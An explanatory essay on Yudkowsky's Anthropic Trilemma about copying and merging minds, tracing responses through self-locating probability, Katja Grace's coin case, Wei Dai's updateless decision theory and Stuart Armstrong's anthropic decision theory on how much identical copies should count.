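# Updateless decision theory and Yudkowsky's Anthropic Trilemma

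## What is the Anthropic Trilemma?

The Anthropic Trilemma is a thought experiment about what a person should expect to experience if technology can copy minds and merge them again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, posted it in September 2009 on LessWrong, the discussion site he had founded earlier that year. *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a lottery player who seems able to use some computing power to make winning the experience they should expect. It lists five responses, none of which satisfied Yudkowsky. The puzzle belongs to anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from their own existence and their place among other observers. It has since become a test case for updateless decision theory (UDT), an approach to choice proposed by the cryptographer Wei Dai that does not rely on expectations about one's own next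 experience.

### Copying, merging and counting

An operator could stop a conscious computer program, copy its state onto a second machine and start both. Both copies would have the same memories from before the copying. If one will then see a red room and the other a green room, the program's natural forecast beforehand is a 50% chance of seeing each. This forecast is a subjective anticipation, the probability a person assigns to what they will experience next.

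Merging combines several identical running copies of a mind into one. In Yudkowsky's procedure, a computer compares two programs bit by bit, keeps each bit on which they agree, and deletes the whole program if it finds any disagreement. The surviving program depends equally on both originals. Copies can merge this way only if they have received the same inputs and stayed synchronized. Yudkowsky had explored the idea in April 2008 in *Where Physics Meets Experience*, a story about aliens called Ebborians whose flat brains split into two thinner ones. One Ebborian concludes that if brains could split and rejoin, their owner could expect to win any lottery that involved splitting.

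The trick depends on each copy's weight of experience, or measure, which is how much its experience counts when a person divides anticipation among several future selves. A program that runs on three processors might have three times the weight of a program that runs on one, or the same weight. Yudkowsky provisionally assumed that it has three times the weight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two rules for a related question, which observer one already is. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagined a world of a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells with blue outer walls and ten in cells with red ones. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. This follows from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from the actual observers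 in a chosen class.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers in one's position. It matters when the number of observers is uncertain. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one man on tails and two men on heads. A man who wakes there in the dark should give tails a probability of 1/2 under SSA alone, and 1/3 if he also accepts SIA. Bostrom rejects SIA. LessWrong's *self indication assumption* words the rule differently, saying that an observer should reason like a random pick from all possible observers, each weighted by the probability of existing. The lottery trick also weights outcomes by chance times number of observers, although the lottery player applies this weighting to the future.

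### The lottery, step by step

The player is a computer program with one lottery ticket and billion-to-one odds against winning. A quantum event picks the winning number. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome happens in some branch of reality, so every ticket wins in some branch. Just before the drawing, the player suspends itself and leaves instructions for the computer. In the branch where the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the player and wakes them all for ten seconds, long enough to read "You won!" on a screen. It then suspends the copies, merges them into a single program and starts that program. In the other branches, it just wakes the player.

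Five seconds after waking, the winning branch has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and holds 10¹² copies, and multiplying the two gives it a weight of 1,000. The losing branches together have a weight of almost exactly 1. If anticipation is proportional to weight, the odds of having won are therefore 1,000 to 1, or about 99.9%. By fifteen seconds, the merge has left one player in the winning branch, so its weight has fallen to 10⁻⁹ and the same method gives a one in a billion chance of having won.

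The law of total probability ties the two moments together:

P(win at 15 s) = P(win at 15 s | win at 5 s) × P(win at 5 s) + P(win at 15 s | loss at 5 s) × P(loss at 5 s)

The lottery result doesn't change between five and fifteen seconds, so the first conditional probability is about 1 and the second is about 0. The right-hand side comes to 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001, or 99.9%, but counting copies at fifteen seconds gave one in a billion.

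*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024) derives copy counting from the philosopher Adam Elga's principle that a person who knows that several indistinguishable copies exist should give equal credence to being each of them. Suppose a random process produces outcome i with probability pᵢ and then leaves mᵢ copies of the person. Suppose also that the person is copied N times beforehand and each copy goes through the process separately. For large N, about N × pᵢ of the runs end in outcome i, and about N × pᵢ × mᵢ people see it. Equal credence then makes the probability of seeing i proportional to mᵢ × pᵢ.

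Suppose each of the N people is told, before the process starts, which copy they are. This information doesn't affect what follows, so their probabilities should not change, but each of them now faces a single run. The weighting mᵢ × pᵢ therefore holds for one player and one lottery, and it gives Yudkowsky's 1,000 to 1. Jones and Müller do not endorse Elga's principle, but their derivation shows that anyone who rejects weighting by the number of copies must also reject an assumption that seems harmless.

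### The five horns

Yudkowsky called each available answer a horn. The first is to accept the trick. The player accepts the 99.9% probability of having won at five seconds and, because winners stay winners, expects to have won at fifteen seconds too. Yudkowsky described this as having "anthropic psychic powers" that let the player steer their own future into a chosen branch without anyone else being able to detect it. One commenter pointed out that the player could also use the trick to crack someone's encryption key with a random number generator.

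The problem is clearest if the player has a friend who is never copied. Both know the whole set-up, yet the friend puts the chance of a win at one in a billion. Jones and Müller proved a small theorem about this sort of disagreement. In their version, Freya is copied M times if a coin lands heads, while her companion Wigner is never copied. Freya should give tails a probability of 1/(M + 1) and Wigner should give it 1/2, although they have the same information and are predicting the same toss. Elga's principle and the rule about irrelevant news are therefore incompatible with the requirement that two people with the same theory and the same knowledge agree. A defender of the trick can reject that requirement, but this is a large concession.

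Bostrom gave a different answer when Yudkowsky asked him about the problem. According to Yudkowsky, he said the player should expect to find at five seconds that they have won, and at fifteen seconds that they have lost. This second horn keeps both copy counts but gives up the law that connects them. The player must also expect a sequence that nobody will experience, since everyone who reads "You won!" later remembers winning.

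A commenter on Yudkowsky's post tried to fix the problem by arguing that merging N people into one destroys N − 1 of them. A winner at five seconds would then have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the winner who remains at fifteen. The first term of the sum shrinks from 0.999 to about 10⁻¹², and if the player survives, the chance of having won is again one in a billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the player must now be 99.9% sure of dying when the ten seconds are up. Another commenter doubted that anyone dies, because merging identical copies looks much like removing half the atoms from a computer's needlessly thick wires, which wouldn't harm the person running on it.

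The third horn is to deny that anyone has a personal future. On this view, Yudkowsky has no more reason to anticipate being himself in five seconds than to anticipate being Britney Spears. The lottery question then has no answer, because there is no future self for it to be about. Yudkowsky objected that this would make selfishness incoherent, since a selfish man could jump off a cliff without fear, knowing that someone else would hit the ground. He could not give up the question "What will I see happen next?", and he defended it in the comments.

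Yudkowsky's version of this horn is extreme. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose view Jones and Müller summarise, held that questions of identity can be empty when a person branches, and that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. Someone who follows Parfit can still care more about the person at the foot of the cliff than about Britney Spears. But Parfit's view doesn't give a probability for what a person will experience after branching. Neither does Theodore Sider's account, on which a person facing duplication can truly say both "I will wake in the blue room" and "I will wake in the green room". Physics doesn't supply a probability either. Jones and Müller argue that any value between 0 and 1 for what the duplicated person will see fits everything an outside observer could measure in a classical experiment.

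One could instead deny that extra copies add weight. A trillion identical winners would then count as one, and the 99.9% would never arise. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this position Unification and argues against it. If the universe is infinite, as it may well be, random processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Suppose astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin. Normally that is good evidence, because in a universe at 2.7 kelvin far more observers read 2.7 than read 3.1 by error or delusion. Under Unification, each distinct experience exists exactly once however many brains have it, so readings of 3.1 are as common as readings of 2.7. Bostrom concludes that we could no longer learn about the world from observation in the usual way. He also objects on moral grounds that torturing someone would cause no new pain if an exact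 copy of the resulting brain state already existed in another galaxy.

Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty when he wrote that this fourth horn leads to the Boltzmann brain problem. Boltzmann brains are observers that form by chance fluctuations in a thermal bath, with false memories, rather than through a Big Bang and evolution. If the number of copies doesn't matter, a reader's orderly future counts for no more than the chaotic future of a duplicate that formed by chance. Counting copies helps only if ordinary observers are the majority, and some cosmological models predict that Boltzmann brains outnumber them. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues that such models "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", because anyone who believed them would have to distrust the observations that support them.

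The problem is still open. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate Müller's proposal that the chance of an observer's next state depends only on the present state and on what an ideal method of induction would predict from it. The number of physical duplicates is not part of that rule. The proposal requires treating the external world as derivative, which McQueen, a realist, objects to.

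Denying weight to copies may not stop the trick. If each of the trillion winners sees a slightly different scene and then forgets the detail, the computer can still merge them as before. But for ten seconds they had a trillion different experiences, and Unification gives no reason to count these as one. In the comments, Silas Barta proposed that copies in lockstep count once, because a computer running the universe would need to store only one of them, while a duplicate that arose independently in a distant galaxy counts separately. Yudkowsky thought this was progress, and then asked about processes that split, notice different tiny details, and merge by forgetting them.

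The last horn is an observation about quantum physics. The Born rule sets the probability of an outcome equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and splitting the outcome into branches does not change the total. If a quantum process split the winner into a trillion branches, each would carry a trillionth of the original 10⁻⁹. The total would be 10⁻⁹ both at five seconds and after the branches had recombined. The law of total probability holds, and no one gains psychic powers. Yudkowsky found it remarkable that the only kind of splitting people have really experienced works in just the way that avoids the puzzle. He could not see how to write a similar rule for computers, where an owner can add processors, remove them, or move them from one mind to another.

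Yudkowsky called this list of five a trilemma because he doubted that the fourth horn changes anything, since a player who adds the forgetting step still faces the first three choices. The appeal to quantum measure comes without a rule that a program on ordinary hardware could follow.

### Grace's coin

In May 2011 Katja Grace, a researcher on anthropic reasoning, showed that the conflict arises even without merging. In her smaller case, a fair coin decides the lottery. The player wakes once as a single person, who has either won or lost, and goes back to sleep. A winner then wakes again as four copies, and a loser as one.

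Grace compared two principles for calculating the chance of being a winner at the second waking. Under "follow the crowd", the player expects a future more strongly the more copies of the player it contains. The weights are 4 × 1/2 for winning and 1 × 1/2 for losing, which gives 80%. The other, which she called the "blatantly obvious principle", is the law of total probability as Yudkowsky applied it, and it gives 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2, or 50%. Both principles divide anticipation by objective chance when the coin lands. When the winner is copied, the first gives each of the four copies the winner's full share, while the second splits that share among them.

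Grace offered three ways out, each of which keeps anticipation and makes it consistent. In one, a person's future might be a single thread that follows one path at every fork. Each winning copy then has a 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance of being the player's future, so the four together have a 50% chance. People who are already at the second waking, and cannot tell whether the thread runs through them, should still be 80% confident that they have won, as SIA recommends. The figures differ because "I" refers to different people. She compared this to families, where a person is more likely to have come from a family with many children, but that does not mean they will have many children themselves.

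On the single-thread view, the chance of experiencing a win in Yudkowsky's lottery is one in a billion at both moments, though a copy who has just woken and not yet looked at the screen should be 99.9% confident of having won. This view also weakens his reason for letting the number of copies affect what people anticipate. The defence against Boltzmann brains requires counting copies when people ask where they are now, but Grace saw no need to count them when people ask where they are going. The view's weak point is its assumption of a single thread. One reader replied that nothing could distinguish having copy A as one's only future from having copy B, since every memory and experience would be the same either way.

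Her second resolution treats all the copies as the player's future. The player then has a 50% chance of becoming four people, with no further probability assigned to becoming any particular one of them. This avoids the hidden thread, but if the four copies will wake in rooms of different colours, the player can't assign a probability to seeing any particular colour.

Grace's remaining option defines anticipation as the share of one's future selves who have a given experience. Following the crowd is then correct, and the answer is 80%. The law of total probability still holds, as long as the player uses the probability that someone at the second waking descends from a win. That probability is 80%, because four of the five possible people there descend from a win and all five are weighted equally. The "obvious" calculation used 50%, the probability of a win for someone at the first waking.

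The same reasoning makes Bostrom's answer to the original lottery defensible. At fifteen seconds, only a billionth of the total weight has a win in its past, whatever the proportion was at five seconds. The second horn therefore need not violate probability theory, but it does require the player to give up the idea of travelling along one path from the first moment to the second.

Grace admitted that none of this settles which expectations are justified. The choice between 50% and 80% depends on whether a person's future consists of one thread, all the copies, or a proportion of them, and the probability calculus is consistent with any of the three.

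## How does updateless decision theory handle the copies?

Grace's resolutions are all attempts to save anticipation, which Wei Dai had already given up on. He began working on the problem in 1997, spent a long time looking for consistent probabilities of future experience, and concluded that agents who can copy and merge themselves should not use such probabilities to make decisions. Under his alternative, UDT, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that fixes an action for every possible observation. It picks the policy that does best according to its original probabilities, and every copy then follows that policy.

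### The algorithm

Dai described UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, the month before Yudkowsky posted the trilemma. His agent is an algorithm, S, that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a program that calls S wherever the agent has a decision to make. If the world contains two copies of the agent in the same state, the program calls S twice with the same input and gets the same output both times, so the agent can't choose for one copy alone. The agent works out how the world program would run for each possible output, and returns the output that leads to the run it prefers.

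An agent may not know which program describes its universe. In the simplest case, it assigns a probability to each candidate and a utility to each execution history, a complete record of how a program ran. It keeps these probabilities no matter what it observes, which is why the theory is called "updateless".

Dai illustrated this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates has nothing to gain by paying. But if the agent starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100. A UDT agent therefore pays. It still uses its observations, because a policy can prescribe different actions for different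 observations. In another of Dai's examples, an agent forecasts the colours of balls drawn from an urn. The best policy is to report the proportion of red balls remaining, as a Bayesian who updates would.

In this first version, the agent chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai assumed that good choices for each input would together make a good policy, but in February 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample, which *UDT1.01* quotes. The difficulty is coordination between copies with different inputs. Suppose two copies learn that they are number 1 and number 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. The best button for each depends on which one the other presses, so neither can choose by considering only its own input. In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Two of the four possible mappings win,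 and if both copies break the tie by the same rule, they select the same mapping and press different buttons.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the corrected version as a formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over all E

Here f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program. U(E) is the utility of those histories, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm implemented f. The algorithm finds the mapping with the highest expected utility before it uses its input, and then looks up the output which that mapping gives for the input. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and didn't specify how it works, since he had no general account of how to reason about mathematical facts one can't yet prove.

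The formula contains no indexical probability (the probability that one is a particular person, copy or moment) and no probability of seeing "You won!" next. M applies to whole histories, and a history with a trillion copies is still one history. The number of copies matters only if it changes what happens in a history or how much the agent values that history.

### Pricing a ticket

UDT applies to the lottery only if the player has a decision to make. Suppose each copy, on waking and before reading the screen, may pay c for a side bet that returns 1 if the lottery ticket won. The copies all have the same input, so they all buy or all refuse. Let p be the chance of winning, and suppose N copies are awake after a win and one after a loss.

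If every copy makes its own payment and collects its own winnings, and the player values all this money equally, the expected value of buying is

pN(1 − c) − (1 − p)c

This expected value is zero at the break-even price, c = pN/(pN + 1 − p). If each world has only one purchase and one payout, however many copies press the button, the expected value is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c, and the break-even price is p.

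| Case | p | N | Every copy's payoff counts | One payoff per world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's coin, second waking | 1/2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Grace's coin, if the four winners merged | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yudkowsky's lottery, five seconds | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹² | about 0.999 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Yudkowsky's lottery, fifteen seconds | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

If the bet costs 0.90 at five seconds and all the copies' winnings go into a shared fund, a win brings the fund a trillion profits of 0.10. With a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, the expected gain is 100, against an almost certain loss of 0.90. The player should therefore buy, and the bookmaker risks having to pay a trillion customers. If the operator instead accepts one bet on behalf of all the copies and credits the account that the merged player will own, buying loses 0.90 in nearly every branch and earns 0.10 in one branch out of a billion,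 so the player should refuse. After the merge there is only one buyer, so the two methods agree.

The figures of 99.9% and one in a billion conflict as answers to the question "Have I won?", but not as prices, because they belong to different bets. A commenter on Grace's post made the same point about her coin. If the copies bet for a charity they all support, they should accept odds of 4 to 1 on a win at the second waking and even odds at the first, when only one person can bet.

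A bookmaker can't exploit the fall in price by selling bets for 0.99 at five seconds and buying them back for almost nothing at fifteen. If the merged player inherits all the copies' bets, it holds a trillion bets after a win and one after a loss, so a policy of selling them all breaks even at 0.999 each, as before. The low price applies only to a new bet offered once to the merged player.

The computer makes the copies after the drawing, so the player wins the jackpot in the same share of branches, p, under every policy. A player who wants the money to spend afterwards gains nothing from copying and wastes some computing power. A player who values ten seconds of joy for each copy does gain, since a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion happy copies is worth a thousand happy copies for certain. But that player could do a billion times better by skipping the lottery and making a trillion copies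 when already happy.

### The case for dropping anticipation

Dai had reasoned this way before he had a formal theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) imagined a mad scientist who has uploaded a prisoner into a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of the prisoner. The prisoner must then guess whether it landed on 0, and a correct guess wins financial support for their family. Counting copies gives 0 a probability of 0.91, because the expected number of prisoners is 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 from a roll of 0 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the other rolls. Dai would still guess "not 0", since that supports the family in nine times as many universes.

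Stathis Papaioannou replied that the answer would change if the scientist copied the family too, or if the prisoner wanted a selfish reward. The break-even formula supports him, since with p = 0.1 and N = 91 the price is 0.91 when every copy's payoff counts. Hal Finney argued that if the copies lived apart for several days, most people would find the 0.91 compelling but still guess "not 0" for the family's sake. He took this to mean that the guess reveals little about subjective probability. Dai answered that people have no reason to compute a probability they then ignore. Given Finney's objection, though, the example shows only that the prisoner can choose well without the 0.91, not that the 0.91 is meaningless.

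Dai later turned this into a general demand that beliefs "pay rent" in decisions, adapting Yudkowsky's earlier statement that they should pay rent in anticipated experiences. He told Grace that without a decision theory, nothing constrains anthropic reasoning, and people might as well believe anything. Grace replied that Bayesian updating already constrains beliefs. She also saw no reason to trust her intuitions about reasonable decisions more than her knowledge of probability theory.

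Dai answered that updating itself needs a justification, and that the usual one fails under indexical uncertainty. *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* raises a related problem for expected utility theory. Under the axiom of independence, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in place of A. This is sensible for a coin toss, where A and C never happen together. But if p is the probability of being one of two copies, both outcomes happen, one to each copy, and C may affect how much A is worth.

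Dai's main example, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, was a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had introduced in 1997. A driver reaches up to two identical intersections, X and then Y, and can't tell which one he is at because he doesn't remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at X gives a payoff of 0, exiting at Y gives 4, and continuing past both gives 1. If he continues with probability q at each intersection, his expected payoff from the start is q² + 4q(1 − q). This is highest at q = 2/3, where it is about 1.33.

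At an intersection, the driver may feel that he should first estimate the probability α that he is at X. His expected payoff then seems to be

α[q² + 4q(1 − q)] + (1 − α)[q + 4(1 − q)]

The driver always reaches X and reaches Y a fraction q of the time, so a commenter set α to 1/(1 + q). This makes the expression largest when q is about 0.53, but a driver who uses that value earns only about 1.28. The commenter explained that the calculation counts trips through both intersections twice, although each trip pays once. A lottery player makes the same mistake by paying 0.999 for a bet that pays once per world.

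The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry had kept the probability of being at X and used it in a way that permits the right answer. But their method can also permit other choices, and it rules out every choice if the driver can't randomise. A UDT agent calculates 2/3 from the start and acts on it at each intersection. In a comment on the trilemma, Dai extended the argument to anticipation. Suppose the driver learns which intersection he is at just after choosing. His probability of seeing "X" should then equal his probability of being at X, so if decision theory has no place for the probability of being at X, it has none for the probability of seeing "X" either. A driver who has settled on 2/3 can still calculate afterwards that α is 0.6. He doesn't need this number to choose, but he could use it to price a separate bet at each intersection.

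In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma*, the LessWrong writer rwallace made a different argument against anticipation, using a story about a society that lets each person have 99 copies but leaves all property with the original. A machine makes the copies one at a time. A customer reasons that each step leaves a 50% chance of still being the original, so the chance after 99 steps is 0.5⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. For an extra fee, a prototype machine makes all the copies at once, which seems to raise the chance to 1%. The customer pays, and later hears from a friend that the prototype takes three milliseconds per copy, so the copies weren't simultaneous.

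According to rwallace, anticipation is like the concept of life. Both work well in ordinary cases, but there need not be a unique answer about whether a virus is alive or which copy one will become. One reader objected that multiplying the 0.5s is a mistake, but whether it is depends on the view of personal identity. On Grace's single-thread view, the multiplication is correct and the order of copying matters a great deal. If anticipation follows the share of future selves, both machines give 1%. The story therefore counts more against the single-thread view than against anticipation in general. A UDT agent doesn't have to choose between these views to decide about the fee. Either machine produces one owner and 99 dependants, so the agent has no reason to pay extra.

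Dai added a harder case in a comment on the story. Someone will make a copy of you and label the two people A and B at random. A can press a button and be tortured, or not press it, in which case B is tortured for longer. Beforehand, you would want A to press it. Once the labels are known, A expects to feel torture only if A presses. Dai thought that a rational A would press anyway, to stay consistent with the earlier preference, and that A's anticipation would then not affect the decision. Another commenter replied that this might show only that you had agreed to a trade in which each copy considers the other's interests. A could keep that agreement and still dread the torture.

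Another LessWrong contributor, ata, made the broadest version of the argument, treating decisions as fundamental and probabilities as useful only for making them. ata's example was Sleeping Beauty, a well-known puzzle in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

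ata asked how the experimenters would score her answer. If she earns a dollar for each correct guess, always guessing tails earns $1 on average and always guessing heads earns $0.50. If only Monday's guess counts, the two are equally good. If every waking incurs a logarithmic penalty, a stated probability of 1/3 for heads costs 1.38 bits on average, against 1.5 bits for 1/2. Without a scoring rule, ata compared the dispute to arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. An opponent replied that probability questions can be made precise without money, by asking either about a week in which Beauty wakes at least once or about the present waking. That is a fair reply to the charge of ambiguity. ata also allowed beliefs a second job, to let people be surprised by some experiences and so learn how well they are doing, which is close to what anticipation does.

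### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, developed these wagers into a theory that he describes as the anthropic version of UDT. Each time Beauty wakes, she may pay x for a coupon that returns £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she can commit her later selves to a maximum price. If she adds up the money from all her wakings, her expected gain is

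½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

and she should pay up to £2/3. If she treats the two wakings as different people and averages their gains, the expected value is 1/2 − x, and her limit is £1/2. Armstrong argues that the same prices hold if there is no Sunday Beauty and a machine creates one or two people after the toss, because the choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.

The price someone will pay depends on what they think their decision controls as well as on whether they follow SIA or SSA, so the first price isn't proof of SIA, nor the second of SSA. Armstrong calls the belief that one's choice settles only one's own purchase "individual impact", and the belief that it settles every copy's purchase "total impact". A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, makes the same bets as a believer in SIA with individual impact or a believer in SSA with total impact. An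 average utilitarian bets like a believer in SSA with individual impact. Combining SIA with total impact counts the second waking twice and gives a maximum price of £0.80. A Beauty who paid £0.75 on that basis would lose an average of 12.5 pence per experiment.

*Anthropic probabilities answering different questions* gives Armstrong's later explanation of why decision theory works so well here. The rival probabilities answer different questions, and an agent's values determine which question is relevant. He applies this to SSA's reference class, its chosen class of observers. Enlarging the class changes the probabilities, and nobody has a clear rule for where to stop. For an average utilitarian, the corresponding choice is whose welfare to include. If Beauty averages over her copies and ten other people, her limit rises from £0.50 to about £0.65, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows.

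Selfish agents are less straightforward, because their decisions depend on which copies count as the self. Suppose the machine creates either Beauty or an identical Snow White on heads, with equal chance, and both on tails. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses nothing in a world containing only Snow White, so her limit is £2/3. If she cares about whichever of them exists on heads, her limit is £1/2. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Armstrong applied one such set of values to Yudkowsky's puzzle. He would not give up a chocolate bar now so that a single copy could have two after a win, because a win is unlikely and his values average the two bars over a trillion copies. The expected return is two millionths of a trillionth of a bar.

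These results hold for identical copies, who know that they will all decide alike. For agents who differ, Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings", restrictions on the agents' joint decisions that come true if both agents believe them. Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to pay 5 pence more. They can still count on deciding alike, and so can cooperate, at any price below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above it. Armstrong doesn't claim that this part of the theory is the only rational way to decide. He also leaves open how agents with different interests would agree to divide what they gain by cooperating.

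## How much should each copy count?

All of these calculations take the agent's values as given. In his comment on the trilemma, Dai asked why people don't just switch to UDT and consider the problem solved. He answered that many of people's preferences are about what they expect to experience, while UDT requires preferences about how the world goes, and he saw no obvious way to translate the first kind into the second.

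His example is a person who faces torture in an hour and can first make any number of copies of themselves, none of whom will be tortured. If they make 99 copies and divide anticipation equally among all their future selves, their chance of experiencing torture falls from 100% to 1%. But one person still suffers all of the torture.

A UDT agent compares the two histories, and the result depends on its utility function. Suppose the torture is worth −T and an ordinary hour is worth v. If the agent adds up welfare, making 99 copies changes the total from −T to −T + 99v, so the only reason to make them is that their own hours are good. If it averages welfare, the value becomes (−T + 99v)/100, and copying is about as good as making the torture a hundredth as bad. If it cares only about its original body, copying makes no difference. UDT can work with any of these utility functions, and the agent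 can't tell which one it has from a strong fear of torture.

Dai thought one promising approach was to ask what evolution would do. Wherever its preferences are ambiguous or incoherent, the agent would adopt the version that leads to the most evolutionary success. But he noted that the answer depends on how one samples reality. If the sample heavily favours worlds where winning lottery numbers follow the digits of pi, the successful creatures in it will be those that expect the digits of pi. The proposal therefore needs a natural measure of how much of reality each world makes up, and Dai could only suggest that algorithmic complexity might supply one. It also needs a definition of success. He preferred the amount of reality under an agent's influence to the number of its copies or descendants, because otherwise agents should just make more copies of themselves.

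### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Before Yudkowsky posted the trilemma, Dai had made the more general point that UDT converts problems of anthropic reasoning into problems of ethics. He used a thought experiment that Bostrom had devised against SIA. Physicists have two remaining theories of everything, T1 and T2, which seem equally likely. The universe contains 10²⁴ observers according to T1 and 10³⁶ according to T2. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher says they don't need to. By SIA, T2 is already a trillion times more likely, because it has a trillion times as many observers.

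To turn this into a decision, Dai supposed that the experiment costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume T2, they will build a power plant that will blow up and kill someone if T1 is true. A UDT agent doesn't update on its own existence, so it keeps its even odds on the two theories. But its algorithm runs about a trillion times as often in a T2 world as in a T1 world, so a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills.

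Someone who adds up small savings without limit should skip the experiment, since a trillion dollars is far more than anyone normally spends to save a life. This is what the philosopher advises, but it doesn't require believing that T2 is more likely. Someone who averages over all observers should run the experiment, because the larger population in T2 cancels the larger number of savings, and the choice is again between one dollar and one life at even odds. Dai compared the problem to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an enormous number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. In Armstrong's (2011) anthropic decision theory, the right choice similarly depends on how much the agents care about one another.

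Dai saw three ways to respond. People with strong intuitions about evidence and weak ones about morality can adjust their morality to fit, while those with stronger moral intuitions can adjust their epistemology. Others can object that beliefs shouldn't be tied so closely to values, which would make the whole approach misguided. Dai had gone back and forth between the first two, sometimes arguing for giving individuals less weight according to a measure based on complexity and sometimes thinking that the choice of a prior might be more or less arbitrary.

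### Do identical copies add up?

The trillion lottery winners are a harder case than the observers in T2, because for ten seconds they may all have exactly the same experience. Dai discussed such copies in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, using a thought experiment. Omega tells you that you live in a simulation, that 100 identical copies of it are running in different places, and that the organisation paying for them is almost out of money. The organisation can either shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running until the end of the universe, or gamble at 99 to 1, keeping all 100 if it wins and losing all of them if it doesn't.

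The expected number of surviving simulations is one either way, so someone who gives every copy full value should be indifferent. Dai preferred to keep one for certain and guessed that most people would too. A commenter attributed this to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people are risk averse about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so applying the same reasoning to simulations already assumes that extra copies add less value.

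One reader argued the opposite case by asking what would happen if someone richer were certain to keep another 50 copies running. Indifference would then seem more reasonable, and in a large enough universe there probably are other copies somewhere. The reader still thought that switching off all 100 copies and spending the money on a good time would be worse than either original option, but concluded that indifference between those two was "counterintuitive but not wrong". Dai also knew that his own intuition could lead to a view few people hold. If one surviving copy is nearly as good as a hundred, people shouldn't much mind dying as long as copies of them live on in other quantum branches.

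*MWI, copies and probability* describes a LessWrong poll in which most respondents put little value on extra copies of themselves that they would never interact with, whether or not the copies stayed in lockstep. This is evidence of what some people want, though the respondents had no experience of being copied. Dai linked to his post again in November 2025 in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he thought might still need explaining to people outside his circle.

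Multiplying value by the number of copies also requires knowing how many there are. One commenter on Armstrong's work imagined a mind running on a computer with wires so thick that an engineer could slice the whole machine lengthwise into two working halves. If the halves are two people after the cut, it is unclear whether they were already two people before it. The commenter thought any answer would be partly a matter of definition.

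### Armstrong's chocolate bars

In February 2011 Armstrong wrote three posts looking for a consistent way to value copies. He distinguished indexical utility, the value someone places on what happens to themselves, from non-indexical utility, the value they place on the state of the world whoever they are. Wanting a chocolate bar is indexical, while wanting every hungry person to have a good meal is non-indexical.

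*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* relies on intuition to decide how much each copy counts. A hundred copies having the same nice experience seem no better than one, so before the draw the agent averages over its future copies. Once awake, each copy wants chocolate for itself, and if it is about to be deleted, it transfers that interest to the survivors. The paper calculates probabilities using the self-indication assumption (SIA).

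His lottery has million-to-one odds, and a win produces a trillion copies. Suppose each copy that wakes, before learning the result, may give up one bar and receive two if the ticket won. SIA gives odds of 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 10⁶ to 1 on having won, so the expected gain is

2 × 10⁶/(10⁶ + 1) − 1 ≈ 1 bar

and the copy accepts. Armstrong's post gives the gain as 1999/1001, or about 2. That would be right if the odds were 1,000 to 1 and a winner ended up two bars ahead, but on his stated terms the gain is about 1. The copy accepts in either case.

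Before the draw, the same offer looks terrible, with an expected value of −1 + 2 × 10⁻⁶ bars. The ticket will almost certainly lose, leaving a single player who gives up a bar for nothing, and in the one case in a million where it wins, the average gain is only one bar. The player would pay to stop the copies from getting the offer, and the copies would pay to get it back. If a dealer charges half a bar for each change and then takes the bet, a player who loses the lottery is down two bars. Armstrong took this money pump as proof that his intuitions were badly wrong.

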